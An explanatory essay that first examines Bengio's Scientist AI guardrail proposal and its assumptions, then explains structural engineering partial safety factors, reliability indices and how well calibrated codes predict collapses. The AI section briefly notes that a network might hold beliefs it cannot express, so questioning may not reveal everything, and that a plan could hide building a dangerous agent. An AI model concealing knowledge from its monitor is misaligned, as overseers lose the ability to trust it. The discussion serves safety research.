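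The guarantee is also relative to the posterior, not the truth, because a Predictor is classed as dangerous or safe by the harm that the exact posterior would expect. If the training data contain no sign that a chemical is toxic, a Predictor whose answers lead people to use it can count as safe. The 2024 bound applied to the true probability of harm but required the true theory to be among those considered. The 2026 argument needs a further assumption, *guardrail adequacy*, that even the exact posterior would stay within A_safe over a whole deployment.

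The paper offers a simpler result for readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and guardrail adequacy then makes the system safe in the same relative sense. This requires more computation but no more data, which Bengio sees as an advantage because growing computing power would then improve safety. However, the result doesn't establish how much computation is enough, and it doesn't cover Predictors deployed before that point.

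### How to choose the guardrail threshold

Designers must choose both the threshold for a single answer and A_safe, the limit for the whole deployment. The theorem does not determine either. Bengio and colleagues treat A_safe as a value judgement about acceptable risk and say that the threshold for each answer should be low enough to allow for estimation errors.

Both limits apply to increases in log-odds. In the toxin example, if the risk without an answer were 1 per cent, an increase to 30 per cent would raise the log-odds by about 3.7. Raising the log-odds by 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 1.1, which takes a risk from 50 to 52.5 per cent, or from 1 in a million to 1.1 in a million.

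Small increases can add up. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects add, the total is 10, which turns a risk of 1 in a million into about 2 per cent. To keep the total below 0.1, the designer would have to limit each answer's increase to 0.0001. At a risk of 1 in a million, the Predictor would need to detect a difference in probability of about 1 in 10 billion. It is hard to see how a neural network could be that accurate about rare disasters.

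The paper suggests dividing the total among a fixed number of answers, or tracking the risk already used. Either way, a system's designers would have to show how the effects of its answers combine. A stricter A_safe also has a drawback for the proof, because more Predictors then count as dangerous and R_shell may rise. Bengio and colleagues describe this tradeoff but do not resolve it.

Using the threshold also means assuming that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. That is reasonable for questions about toxins, but not for a medical emergency in which silence could be fatal. Such cases need a separate analysis and, for an agent, a safe default action.

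### Objections and practical progress

The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that an AI cannot learn what causes what without acting on the world. One commenter replied that it helps a great deal to make simple assumptions, for example that causes generally come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The post's author answered that such a system would only organise human knowledge and would not be a scientist.

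Bengio and colleagues allow the training data to include experiments that other people ran, and they let separate code around the Predictor search for information. This largely answers the objection about causes, because an experiment is informative whoever performs it. But the theorem does not cover agents built around the Predictor, so it cannot guarantee the safety of a system that chooses its own experiments.

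The post also warns that a plan to cure cancer might include building a dangerous agent. The guardrail should withhold such a plan if the Predictor foresees the danger. But the paper concedes that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words, so asking it about its reasoning might not reveal everything it knows.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio argued that Scientist AI might be more capable than current systems as well as more honest. Wiblin doubted this because, if it were true, AI companies would have a strong reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that the mathematics was not yet public and that competition kept the companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods. He responded to the worry that the design might arrive too late by saying that even a 1 per cent chance of human extinction justified trying. That is a good argument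 for funding the research, but it is not evidence for or against the assumptions.

Bengio also said the guarantee covers harm an AI causes of its own accord and doesn't stop people from misusing it. The first practical use would be to monitor existing agents. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, but a system on the scale of the leading models would cost billions.

The 2024 bandit program is a working implementation of the guardrail, but only for a problem small enough to calculate exactly. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for a Predictor but reports no experiments with one. It does not give a complete algorithm even for the first step, which is converting ordinary text into labelled facts and claims.

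The paper suggests a cheaper experiment, training an existing language model further with the new data and objective. This could show whether the method improves honesty and accuracy. But the proposed Predictor does not start from such a model, and the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare assumes random initial values. A model that has already learned to imitate people might start with a much larger share of dangerous tendencies, so good results would not show that the theorem's bound is small.

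## How building codes set partial safety factors

Structural engineers also use simple rules with fixed constants instead of a full risk calculation. An engineer designing a floor might multiply the floor's weight by 1.2 and the weight of people and furniture by 1.6, reduce the calculated strength of the beams by another factor, and check that the reduced strength still exceeds the increased load. These *partial safety factors* come from a building code, so the engineer doesn't have to calculate a probability. The people who write the code calculate failure probabilities and try to choose factors that make them about the same for all structures that just pass the check.

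Engineers set partial safety factors using failure probabilities they calculated from measured variation in loads and strengths, rather than from counts of collapsed buildings. They based the target probabilities largely on the designs that older codes already allowed.

### From one safety factor to several

Until the 1960s, codes relied on a single safety factor. A designer might keep the stress in a steel beam below 60 per cent of the stress at which steel stretches permanently, a safety factor of 5/3. In NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a short history of the American work, Bruce Ellingwood writes that nobody could say how likely such a beam was to fail, and that 5/3 was a judgement based on experience.

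A single safety factor applies the same margin to predictable and unpredictable loads. If two roofs have the same factor and must carry the same snow, the heavier one is less likely to fail because most of its load is its own weight, which engineers can predict much better than snow.

The problem is worse when two loads oppose each other. The National Bureau of Standards' *NBS Special Publication 577* (1980), which Ellingwood wrote with Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell, gives an example. A structure's own weight compresses one side with 400 pounds per square inch, while the wind pulls on the same side with 500. The net pull is 100 and the material's tensile strength is 200, so the safety factor appears to be 2. But if the wind load rises by only 20 per cent, to 600, the net pull reaches 200, equal to the tensile strength. Engineers have blamed this weakness for the failure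 of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England.

Partial factors would reveal the problem. Multiplying the wind load by 1.3 and the weight that resists it by 0.9 gives a net pull of 650 − 360 = 290, so the design fails the check.

American concrete designers already used separate factors of 1.4 for permanent weight, 1.7 for floor loads and 0.9 for bending strength in the 1970s, but code committees had chosen these numbers mostly by judgement.

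### The terms in a design check

A *limit state* is a condition beyond which a structure, or part of one, is no longer fit for its purpose. *Ultimate* limit states include breaking, buckling and overturning, while *serviceability* limit states include excessive cracking and vibration. The factors discussed here are for ultimate limit states. In these calculations, "failure" means that one member reaches its limit state, which does not necessarily make the building collapse.

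The *characteristic value* of a strength or load is the value to which a code applies its factor. For strength it is generally the 5 per cent fractile, the value that 5 per cent of samples fall below. According to *Optimal, reliability-based code calibration* (Sørensen, 2002), codes typically use the average for permanent weight, and a value with a 2 per cent chance of being exceeded in any year for wind and snow.

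The *design value* is the characteristic strength divided by its factor, or the characteristic load multiplied by its factor. A structure passes if its design strength is at least as large as the combined design loads. American codes instead multiply the strength by a factor below 1, which has the same effect. For example, multiplying by 0.85 is equivalent to dividing by about 1.18.

### Deriving the reliability index

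Suppose a beam's strength averages 200 units with a standard deviation of 20. The largest load on it in 50 years averages 105 with a standard deviation of 15. The two are independent and normally distributed.

The beam's margin is its strength minus its load, which averages 95. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the margin has a variance of 20² + 15² = 625 and a standard deviation of 25. The beam fails if the margin is negative, which requires it to fall 95/25 = 3.8 standard deviations below its average. This number is the *reliability index*, β (unrelated to the confidence multiplier β_t in SafeOpt). For any normal strength R and load Q,

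$$\beta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_Q}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_Q^2}}, \qquad P(\text{failure}) = \Phi(-\beta)$$

where μ is an average, σ a standard deviation and Φ(−β) the probability that a normal variable falls more than β standard deviations below its average. An index of 3.8 corresponds to about 7 failures in 100,000, and an index of 3 to about 1 in 740. Each extra unit lowers the probability very roughly tenfold, as *Load and resistance factor design* notes.

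The *sensitivity factor* of each quantity is its standard deviation divided by that of the margin. Here it is 20/25 = 0.8 for strength and 15/25 = 0.6 for load. These factors locate the *design point*, the most likely combination of strength and load at which the beam fails:

$$200 - 0.8 \times 3.8 \times 20 = 139.2, \qquad 105 + 0.6 \times 3.8 \times 15 = 139.2$$

So the beam is most likely to fail with an unusually low strength and an unusually heavy load, both about 139. For other distributions and more complicated limit states, a computer finds the design point by repeated approximation.

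### One factor worked in full

The beam's strength has a *scatter* of 10 per cent, meaning that its standard deviation is 10 per cent of its average. The 5 per cent fractile of a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations below the average, so the characteristic strength is 1 − 0.1645 = 0.8355 times the average, or 167.1. The design strength is 1 − 0.8 × 3.8 × 0.10 = 0.696 times the average, or 139.2. The partial factor for strength is therefore

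$$\frac{1 - 0.1645}{1 - 0.304} = \frac{0.8355}{0.696} \approx 1.20$$

If the code uses the average load of 105 as its characteristic value, the load factor is 139.2/105, or about 1.33. A designer can then check the beam using only these two factors and the two characteristic values. If the beam just passes, its reliability index is 3.8.

A common simplification is to use a sensitivity factor of 0.8 for strength in every structure. The table shows how the strength factor then depends on the scatter in strength and the target reliability.

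| Scatter of strength | Target 3.3 | Target 3.8 | Target 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.27 |
| 15% | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.56 |
| 20% | 1.42 | 1.71 | 2.15 |

The large factors in the bottom row depend heavily on the normal distribution, which allows negative strengths. Engineers often use a *lognormal* distribution instead, which allows only positive ones. With a scatter of 20 per cent and a target of 3.8, this change lowers the factor from 1.71 to 1.32. The choice matters because the factor depends on very weak samples, which rarely appear in tests.

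Scatter must also include errors in the engineer's formulas. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) puts the scatter in concrete's compressive strength at 10 per cent, which on its own would give a lognormal factor of 1.15. But the formula for a member's strength adds a scatter of 14 per cent and overestimates the strength by about 3 per cent on average. Including both in the same calculation raises the factor to 1.49, close to the 1.5 that the European codes use.

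A low factor doesn't necessarily mean a small margin. The European factor for structural steel is 1.0, but Köhler and colleagues put the steel's characteristic strength 17 per cent below the average, and only about 1 sample in 10,000 is weaker than that.

These factors fit one beam. Another beam with the same averages but a load standard deviation of 30 instead of 15 would pass the same check with an index of only 2.6. Its failure probability would be about 1 in 240, nearly 60 times that of the first beam. A code has to use the same factors for many different structures, so its writers look for the set that keeps all of them reasonably close to the target, a process called *calibration*.

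### Measuring loads and strengths

By the late 1970s, American committees for steel, concrete and other materials were separately moving towards probability-based design. They might have chosen incompatible load factors, which would have been awkward because most buildings combine several materials. In the summer of 1979, Ellingwood brought Galambos, MacGregor and Cornell to the National Bureau of Standards to develop one set of load factors for all these materials.

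The team first collected statistics on loads and strengths. The table gives some of these statistics, with averages as multiples of the code value. The floor, wind and snow loads are the largest in a 50-year period.

| Quantity | Average / code value | Scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent weight | 1.05 | 10% |
| Floor load | 1.00 | 25% |
| Wind load | 0.78 | 37% |
| Snow load | 0.82 | 26% |
| Steel beam, bending | 1.07 | 13% |
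| Concrete beam, bending | 1.05 | 11% |
| Brick wall, inspected work | 5.3 | 18% |

The calculation for a steel beam combines three sets of measurements. In tests, beams were on average 2 per cent stronger than the formula predicted, with a scatter of 6 per cent. The steel was on average 5 per cent stronger than specified, with a scatter of 10 per cent, and the dimensions were correct on average, with a scatter of 5 per cent. Multiplying the three averages (1.02, 1.05 and 1.00) gives 1.07, and taking the square root of the sum of the squared scatters gives a combined scatter of 13 per cent.

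Nobody had directly measured the largest loads over 50 years. For wind, the team extrapolated from yearly maximum speeds at seven sites, each with 19 to 44 years of records. If a wind speed has a 98 per cent chance of not being exceeded in any one year, and the years are independent, its chance of not being exceeded in 50 years is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent.

For floors, surveys showed that offices carried about 12 pounds per square foot on average at any given time, compared with a basic code value of 50. Models then estimated how often tenants would change and how often people would crowd together. Earlier studies of this kind put the scatter of the 50-year maximum load between 9 and 23 per cent. The National Bureau of Standards team used professional judgement to add 20 per cent for the models' own uncertainty and 5 per cent for the structural analysis. If the modelled scatter is 14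 per cent, these allowances raise it to 25 per cent and account for more than two thirds of the final variance.

The inputs combined measurements with engineers' judgement. For example, the average permanent weight was assumed to be 5 per cent above the code value because many engineers felt that designers tended to underestimate it.

### Calculating the safety of existing designs

The team next calculated the reliability index of members that just met the existing codes. The table shows typical results, with the corresponding failure probabilities over 50 years.

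| Member and load | Reliability index | Calculated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Steel beam, floor load | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| Concrete beam, floor load | 2.8 | 1 in 390 |
| Concrete beam with minimum shear reinforcement, shear | 2.0 | 1 in 44 |
| Steel beam, earthquake in Los Angeles | 1.5 | 1 in 15 |
| Inspected brick wall, floor load | 7.4 | 1 in 15 trillion |

The last figure comes from extending a lognormal curve far beyond any test, and could not have been obtained by counting failed walls. The report calls such figures *notional* probabilities, to be interpreted "at best, in a comparative sense". They are good evidence that the old codes treated brick walls much more cautiously than steel beams, but they don't reliably show how often either fails.

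The results for wind and earthquakes were also lower than those for floor loads. The team suspected that part of the difference was an artefact of the model. For example, cladding can help a frame resist wind, and several members may share the load, but the calculation left out both effects.

### Choosing the American factors

The team set targets of 3.0 for permanent weight with floor or snow loads, 2.5 for combinations with wind and 1.75 for combinations with earthquakes. These values were representative of existing designs, which the profession generally considered satisfactory. The team wanted the new code to produce "essentially the same" designs overall, but with fewer inconsistencies.

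They decided not to raise the wind and earthquake targets to 3.0, because structures did not seem to be having problems. They left the profession to justify the lower values or agree to change them.

For each combination of loads i, they calculated the strength R_target that would meet the target exactly, and the strength R_code that a proposed set of factors would require. They then looked for the factors that minimised

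$$\sum_i p_i \left(R_{target,i} - R_{code,i}\right)^2$$

where p_i represents how common the combination is. For steel beams, the largest weight, 35 per cent, went to designs with a floor load twice the permanent weight. For concrete beams, 45 per cent went to those with a floor load half the permanent weight. The weights were the team's best estimates, not the results of a large survey.

The final factors differ from the mathematical optimum. The best factor for permanent weight was about 1.10, but the team doubted that the profession would accept such a low value and used 1.2. With the permanent-weight factor fixed at 1.2, the best floor-load factor was 2.10 for steel beams and 1.61 or 1.83 for concrete beams, depending on the grade of reinforcement. The team chose 1.6 for every material and compensated by lowering the strength factors. For steel beams, the best strength factor fell from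 0.96 to 0.78.

This kind of compensation works because raising the load factor and lowering the strength factor both make a beam stronger. Sørensen points out that with one factor on each side, calibration determines only their product.

The main check became

$$\text{strength factor} \times \text{strength} \geq 1.2 \times \text{permanent weight} + 1.6 \times \text{floor load}$$

For wind, the load side is 1.2 times the permanent weight, plus 1.3 times the wind load, plus 0.5 times the floor load. The floor-load factor is lower here because a building is unlikely to carry its heaviest floor load during its worst storm. The team assumed that one load reaches its 50-year maximum while the others have ordinary values.

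For steel beams, the new rule shifted required strength toward beams whose loads are less predictable. With a strength factor of 0.85, the required strength is 6 per cent lower than under the old safety factor of 5/3 when the floor load is half the permanent weight, and 6 per cent higher when the floor load is three times the permanent weight. In the team's examples, the reliability index of steel beams ranged from 2.1 to 3.1 under the old rules and from 2.5 to 3.0 under the new ones, although the two sets of examples did not cover exactly the same loads.

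The committees for each material could still choose their own strength factors and targets. The team's examples used a target of 3.0 for concrete beams that bend visibly before they break, 3.5 for concrete members that fail suddenly, and 4.5 for most bolts and welds. The American load standard adopted the load factors in 1982, and according to NIST they were essentially unchanged about two decades later.

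### The European factors

The Eurocodes, ten European standards for structural design, set a target reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings, which implies a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. The corresponding target for a single year is 4.7, or about 1.3 in a million. Over 50 independent years, that annual probability adds up to about 6.5 in 100,000, close to the 50-year figure.

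The Eurocodes' standard load factors are 1.35 for permanent weight and 1.5 for wind, snow and floor loads. Köhler and colleagues tested these factors on 810 design cases, covering nine combinations of material and type of failure. They weighted the cases by importance, giving concrete members in bending 40 per cent of the total. The average reliability index was 3.74, but cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.46.

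They then recalibrated the load factors, this time allowing each variable load its own factor. They minimised the weighted sum of squared differences between each case's index and 3.8.

| Load | Existing factor | Recalibrated factor |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent weight | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| Floor load | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Wind | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| Snow | 1.50 | 2.35 |

The standard deviation fell to 0.24. Most of the remaining spread was between materials, whose strength factors had not been changed. The new values are preliminary, but their pattern matches the American finding that permanent weight needs a smaller factor than engineers are used to, and less predictable loads need larger ones.

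This procedure was not used to set all of the Eurocodes' factors. *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas* (Slobbe, 2022) reports that researchers on the committees for individual materials still do not generally use it, probably because they find it too complex. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) reports that the targets and load factors for the second generation of Eurocodes are still being discussed.

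### Where the targets came from

According to Vrouwenvelder's *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (2023), codes had no formal reliability targets before 1970. Researchers proposed values during the 1970s and early 1980s, and a 1981 German study gave the targets that the Eurocodes later used, 4.7 for one year and 3.8 for 50 years. Vrouwenvelder writes that the central value came from comparison with previous codes, and that the differences around it were based on arguments about economics and human safety. The Eurocodes therefore lower the 50-year target to 3.3 where failure would have minor consequences and raise it to 4.3 where they would be severe.

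Taking a target from old designs cancels out some errors in the model. Suppose the load on the beam in the earlier example really has a standard deviation of 30, but engineers believe it is 15. They calculate an index of 3.8 for the existing beam when the true value is 2.6. If they then set 3.8 as the target and use the same model to design a new beam for the same purpose, they arrive at the same design. The new beam is therefore as safe as the old one, even though their calculated probability of failure is too low by a factor of nearly 60.

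The cancellation works only while the model and the type of structure stay the same. Sørensen warns that targets are closely linked to the statistical models behind them. The American target of 3.0 implies a failure probability about 19 times that of the European 3.8, but the two calculations use different assumptions about loads and strengths, so American buildings do not necessarily fail 19 times as often.

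Economics offers a way to set a target without copying old codes. Vrouwenvelder gives a simple version, in which extra strength X costs C₁ per unit and reduces the yearly failure probability exponentially, P = exp(−X/a). Over n years, with a failure cost of C_f, the total cost is

$$C = C_0 + C_1 X + n\,C_f\,e^{-X/a}$$

Setting the slope to zero gives the cheapest failure probability:

$$P = \frac{a\,C_1}{n\,C_f}$$

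The numerator is the cost of reducing the probability by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If that costs €1,000, and a failure at any time in 50 years would cost €10 million, the best yearly probability is 2 in a million, an index of 4.6. If the extra strength cost ten times as much, the best index would fall only to 4.1, so a rough estimate of costs is enough to set a useful target.

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international group of researchers, publishes one-year targets based on this kind of reasoning. They range from 3.1, where safety is expensive and failure has minor consequences, to 4.7, where safety is cheap and failure has large consequences. Köhler notes in *Target Reliability II* that these targets are based on monetary optimisation, and that deciding which class a structure belongs to is difficult.

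An owner who chooses the cheapest design may still put too little value on lives. One response is to cap the yearly risk to any individual. If a collapse would kill a particular occupant with probability 0.1, and society accepts a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000, the yearly probability of collapse must be at most 1 in 10,000. *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making* (Köhler, 2020) describes another response, in which designers must keep adding strength as long as each statistical life saved costs less than society is willing to pay.

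Neither the economic targets nor the ones taken from old codes account for gross human error, such as an engineer forgetting a load. Köhler argues that the economic optimum is still valid if making a beam slightly stronger would do almost nothing to prevent such failures. Errors then add roughly the same amount to every design's failure probability, so the cheapest design stays the same. But they raise the actual failure rate above the calculated one, so an optimal target is not a forecast of how many structures will fail.

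### Why engineers did not fit the factors to collapses

Collapses are too rare for code writers to set the factors directly from observed failures. If the probability of failure is 7 in 100,000 over 50 years, an engineer would have to follow about 140,000 similar structural members for 50 years to expect ten failures, and materials and building methods would have changed by then.

We learn little about a structure's safety margin from the fact that it is still standing. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that engineers rarely know the actual stresses in a structure, and that reserves of strength are generally unknown because most structures do not collapse. A beam that has stood for 50 years might have been close to failing or three times as strong as it needed to be.

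Failures have influenced the factors indirectly. Investigations of the 1971 San Fernando earthquake and the 1978 collapse of the Hartford Civic Arena roof, among others, exposed weaknesses in American codes and added to the pressure for better ones. Earlier engineers had also revised their rules after failures. The safety targets taken from those rules therefore reflect a long history of collapses, but nobody had converted that history into a failure rate.

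## How well calibrated factors predict real structural failures

Code writers chose partial safety factors to bring calculated failure probabilities close to a target. If those probabilities describe real structures, collapses should happen about as often as calculated. In surveys, the observed and calculated rates are within a factor of about three of each other for most kinds of structure. That agreement is partly a coincidence, because the calculations leave out both a major cause of failure and much of the strength of real structures.

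### Counted collapses and calculated probabilities

*Development of Safety in Structural Standards* (Proske, 2023) compared published failure calculations for eight kinds of structure with counts of collapses. The table gives the median of each, per 100,000 structures per year.

| Structure | Calculated | Counted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 20.0 | 11.7 | 1.7 |
| Dams | 34.6 | 30.2 | 1.1 |
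| Tunnels | 53.0 | 21.5 | 2.5 |
| Retaining walls | 135 | 81.4 | 1.7 |
| Buildings | 1.06 | 0.33 | 3.2 |
| Stadiums | 28.0 | 3.3 | 8.5 |
| Wind turbines | 12.3 | 9.4 | 1.3 |
| Nuclear power plants | 2.04 | 2.31 | 0.9 |

Proske concludes that calculated probabilities of collapse are typically about twice the observed rates. (The paper prints a ratio of 2.5 for stadiums, but its own figures give 8.5.) For common structures, the counts are large enough to take seriously. Applied to Proske's estimates of about 5 million bridges and 2 billion buildings worldwide, the observed rates give roughly 600 bridge collapses and 6,600 building collapses a year.

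The calculations behind the medians vary enormously. Proske and Schmid (2022), in *Comparison of the collapse frequency and failure probability of buildings*, collected 21 publications with calculated yearly failure probabilities ranging from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10^19. They warn that these publications do not represent the world's buildings. Researchers may also be more likely to publish calculations for buildings that worry them, which would raise the median.

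The figures for buildings exclude earthquakes and floods. Including them raises the counted rate 3 to 20 times, to between 1 and 7 in 100,000 a year, and raises the median calculated rate to 60 in 100,000. Proske and Schmid put the top of the counted range at 7 in 10,000, but this looks like a slip, since 20 times their original rate is about 7 in 100,000. With that correction, the median calculated rate is roughly 9 to 60 times the counted rate, so the two agree well for buildings only under ordinary loads.

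The two rates also describe different events. A calculated failure usually concerns one member, while the surveys count buildings that come down at least in part. Many overloaded members never bring down a building, which tends to make the calculated rate overestimate collapses. But a building has many members, any of which could fail, and this has the opposite effect.

*Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) contradicts Proske's result, reporting that many researchers find structures *less* reliable than calculated. Much of the conflict may come from the choice of calculation. The Eurocodes' target for an ordinary building is about 1.3 failures per million a year, the counted rate is 3.3, and the median published calculation is 10.6. Buildings therefore collapse more often than the code writers intended and less often than the published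 studies predict. Part of the gap between the target and the counted rate may exist because many of the world's buildings are older than the Eurocodes or follow other rules.

*Comparison of probability of failure and collapse frequency of bridges* (Proske, 2017) reports good agreement between bridge collapse rates and the targets in modern codes. This is a weak test, because the one-year targets published by the Joint Committee on Structural Safety range from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, and an observed rate was very likely to fall near one of them.

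### Errors that the calculation leaves out

Bruce Ellingwood's *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability* (1987) attributes most structural failures to errors in planning, design, construction and use rather than to random variation in loads and strengths. Ren and colleagues cite studies that attribute 60 to 90 per cent of failures to human error. Partial factors cover only the random variation. The margin they provide may happen to be large enough to absorb a forgotten load or missing reinforcement, but a larger factor does not make such mistakes rarer.

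A car park at Eindhoven Airport partly collapsed during construction in May 2017. The Dutch Safety Board found that the direct cause was a failure to understand the consequences of the floor design. No calculation based on the variation in concrete strength would have included the possibility of such a misunderstanding.

These percentages allow a rough estimate of how well the factors guard against random variation. If errors cause 60 to 90 per cent of the building collapses in the worldwide count, random variation causes only about 0.3 to 1.3 per million a year. The median calculated risk is 10.6 per million, 8 to 32 times higher. The modest ratio of 3.2 in the table would then result from two larger discrepancies that partly cancel. This estimate is crude because the percentages come from other samples of failures and three of the 21 publications included human error.

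The size of the error term varies from place to place. Proske and Schmid found high collapse rates in several developing countries, where people often blame collapses on poor training and human error. Proske adds that countries using the same codes can have different causes of collapse if their engineers and builders have different qualifications. A country can adopt the Eurocodes' factors without having the training and inspection that those factors depend on.

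### Hidden safety

Conversely, calculations also ignore some strength that real structures have. Engineers call this *hidden safety* or *implicit safety*. For example, laboratories often test a beam by itself, but in a building the floor slab on top helps carry the load. Real supports may also hold a beam more firmly than the model assumes. Engineers sometimes discover these reserves when they load-test an existing structure.

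Improving a model can remove a safety margin that came from the old model's errors. Suppose a simple formula in a code overestimates the wind load by 20 per cent, and the load factor is 1.5. A structure designed with that formula can carry 1.8 times the true load. If an engineer replaces the formula with an accurate simulation and keeps the factor of 1.5, the new design will be a sixth weaker. Teichgräber (2024), in *On the edge of structural code development*, therefore proposes changing the factors when a code adopts a more advanced model, to balance the lower uncertainty against the lost reserve.

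So a factor belongs to the formula for which someone calibrated it. Moving it to a more accurate formula can make structures less safe.

### How the tail changes the answer

Even without errors and hidden reserves, engineers normally have too little data to measure a probability near 1 in 100,000, so they fit a distribution to ordinary results and extend it to extreme ones. The table compares two distributions for concrete strength, both with the 10 per cent scatter that Köhler and colleagues use.

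| Samples weaker than | Normal | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the average | 16 in 100 | 16 in 100 |
| 80% of the average | 2.3 in 100 | 1.4 in 100 |
| 70% of the average | 1 in 740 | 1 in 4,700 |
| 60% of the average | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 5 million |

A laboratory that tested 100 samples would expect 16 below the first level and one or two below the second under either distribution, so its results would usually fit both. Yet a sample weaker than 60 per cent of the average is 160 times as likely under one distribution as under the other. Several hundred tests might show which curve fits better overall, but they would probably still include no sample that weak.

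The choice carries over to a whole design, such as the beam with an average strength of 200 and an average load of 105, which had a reliability index of 3.8 when both were normally distributed. The *Gumbel distribution*, a common model for the largest of many values, gives extreme loads a higher probability than the normal distribution does. Changing only the shapes of the distributions gives these failure probabilities:

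| Strength | Load | Probability of failure in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | Normal | 1 in 58,000 |
| Normal | Normal | 1 in 14,000 |
| Lognormal | Gumbel | 1 in 1,700 |
| Normal | Gumbel | 1 in 1,400 |

Every row uses the same beam, averages and standard deviations, but the highest failure probability is about 40 times the lowest. Köhler and colleagues use the combination in the third row. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Civil Engineering*, Fellin, Lessmann and colleagues object to using any single number as an absolute measure of a project's risk, and write that "such magic numbers do not exist". The table supports their objection for failure probabilities calculated from limited data.

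A failure probability also leaves out how bad the failure is. Leblouba, Barakat and Awad (2025), in *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design*, simulated two structures that each failed about once in 100 trials, so their reliability indices were almost equal. One was also exposed to a rare type of extreme load. When it failed, the load exceeded its strength by 2.08 units on average, compared with 1.01 for the other. Broccardo and Royset, in *Beyond the Design Point*, make the same objection to treating the index as a complete summary of safety. SteinGate's test of episode costs has the same weakness.

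### Recalculating the European factors

Engineers can find some errors in the factors without waiting for collapses, by repeating the calibration with better data. The Eurocodes divide concrete strength by 1.5 in most formulas, including the one for *shear*, in which a beam splits along a diagonal crack. Slobbe found that this factor is about 20 per cent too low for beams without shear reinforcement, which would put the best value near 1.9. The best value was 1.53 for a modified version of the formula and 1.36 for a rival formula from the *fib Model Code 2010*, an international model for concrete codes.

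The rival formula needs a smaller factor because it predicts the results of shear tests more accurately. At the same target reliability, it lets engineers count on about 13 per cent more strength.

Slobbe also tried to establish where the 1.5 came from. Experts and background documents gave contradictory accounts of which uncertainties it covers. The same factor applies to bending, where the physics is well understood, and to shear, where the formula is largely a curve fitted to experiments. The committees changed a coefficient inside the shear formula instead of giving shear its own factor. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the 1.5 how much margin either formula contains.

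The best factor also depends on how the calibration penalises deviations from the target reliability. A common method squares the deviation, so a beam with a reliability index 0.5 too low counts the same as one 0.5 too high. Slobbe also used a rule that counts the weak beam 4.4 times as much, reasoning that failures usually cost more than extra material.

A second set of studies examines whether the Eurocodes' rules for combining loads reach their target. Each country can choose one of three rules. The first applies the standard load factors, 1.35 and 1.5, in full. The second requires two checks, one with a reduced variable load and the other with a reduced permanent load, and the structure must satisfy both. The third is the same except that the first check omits the variable load. For a permanent weight of 400 and a floor load of 100, the three rules require strengths of 690, 645 and 609,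 respectively.

Köhler and colleagues calculated average reliability indices of 3.74, 3.51 and 3.48 for the three rules, against a target of 3.8. An index of 3.48 corresponds to about 25 failures in 100,000 over 50 years, more than three times the intended 7. The second and third rules gave more consistent results, though, with standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the first.

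That consistency matters because the weakest designs contribute most of the failures. If the indices follow a normal distribution around their average, the average failure probability is about 34 in 100,000 under the first rule, nearly five times what the target implies. It is about 55 in 100,000 under the other two, so the first rule's advantage is smaller than the average indices suggest. The recalibrated load factors, which cut the standard deviation to 0.24, would lower the probability to about 11 in 100,000 if the average index were 3.8. Most of that improvement comes from shifting strength to the weaker designs.

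European countries have used these rules for about 20 years, and Köhler and colleagues know of no reports that any of the rules led to more failures. This suggests that the factors contain no gross mistakes, but it is weak evidence about a threefold difference, because design and construction errors cause most collapses and would easily hide a difference of that size.

The recalibration also raised the factors for wind and snow well above the present 1.5. These increases may be unnecessary, according to Formichi and colleagues, because several European countries deliberately use high values in their official maps of wind and snow loads. If a map overstates the snow load by 20 per cent, a factor of 1.5 works like a factor of 1.8. When Formichi and colleagues include this reserve, they find that the existing factors meet the target. Köhler and colleagues set each load at exactly the level the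 code intends, so their calculation leaves the reserve out. Which result applies to a country depends on how its maps were drawn, so a single European factor cannot be right for every country.

### What inspection is worth

Partial factors depend on scatter, and inspection can reduce scatter by keeping bad material out of buildings. Suppose half of a supplier's batches contain 2 per cent defective bricks and the other half contain 20 per cent. An inspector tests ten bricks from each batch and accepts the batch only if all ten pass. The inspector accepts 82 per cent of the better batches and 11 per cent of the worse ones, so the worse batches make up about 12 per cent of those accepted.

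Bakeer and Jäger (2025), in *Quality Control and Structural Reliability*, calculate how much this filtering should change a factor. For a lognormal strength, a target index of 3.8 and the usual 5 per cent fractile,

$$\frac{\text{factor before}}{\text{factor after}} = e^{1.4\,(V_{before} - V_{after})}$$

where V is the scatter. If inspection reduces the scatter from 20 to 14 per cent, the ratio is about 1.09 and a factor of 1.5 falls to 1.38. This is the reduction they found for a masonry wall when they combined several kinds of quality control. It would save about 8 per cent of the material.

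The benefit depends on what the inspector checks. In the formula for the wall's strength, a 10 per cent drop in brick strength lowers the masonry's strength by 6 per cent, while the same drop in mortar strength lowers it by less than 2 per cent. Accordingly, Bakeer and Jäger found that controlling the bricks and the workmanship helped most, and controlling the mortar helped little.

These results come from a simulation, so they do not show that inspected walls fail less often. The method also assumes that the inspector's samples are informative, but bricks from one production run tend to be similar, so ten of them provide less information about a batch than ten independent samples would. Once a code lowers its factor to reward inspection, safety depends on the inspections continuing, because there is less margin to cover a missed batch.

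### How codes are corrected

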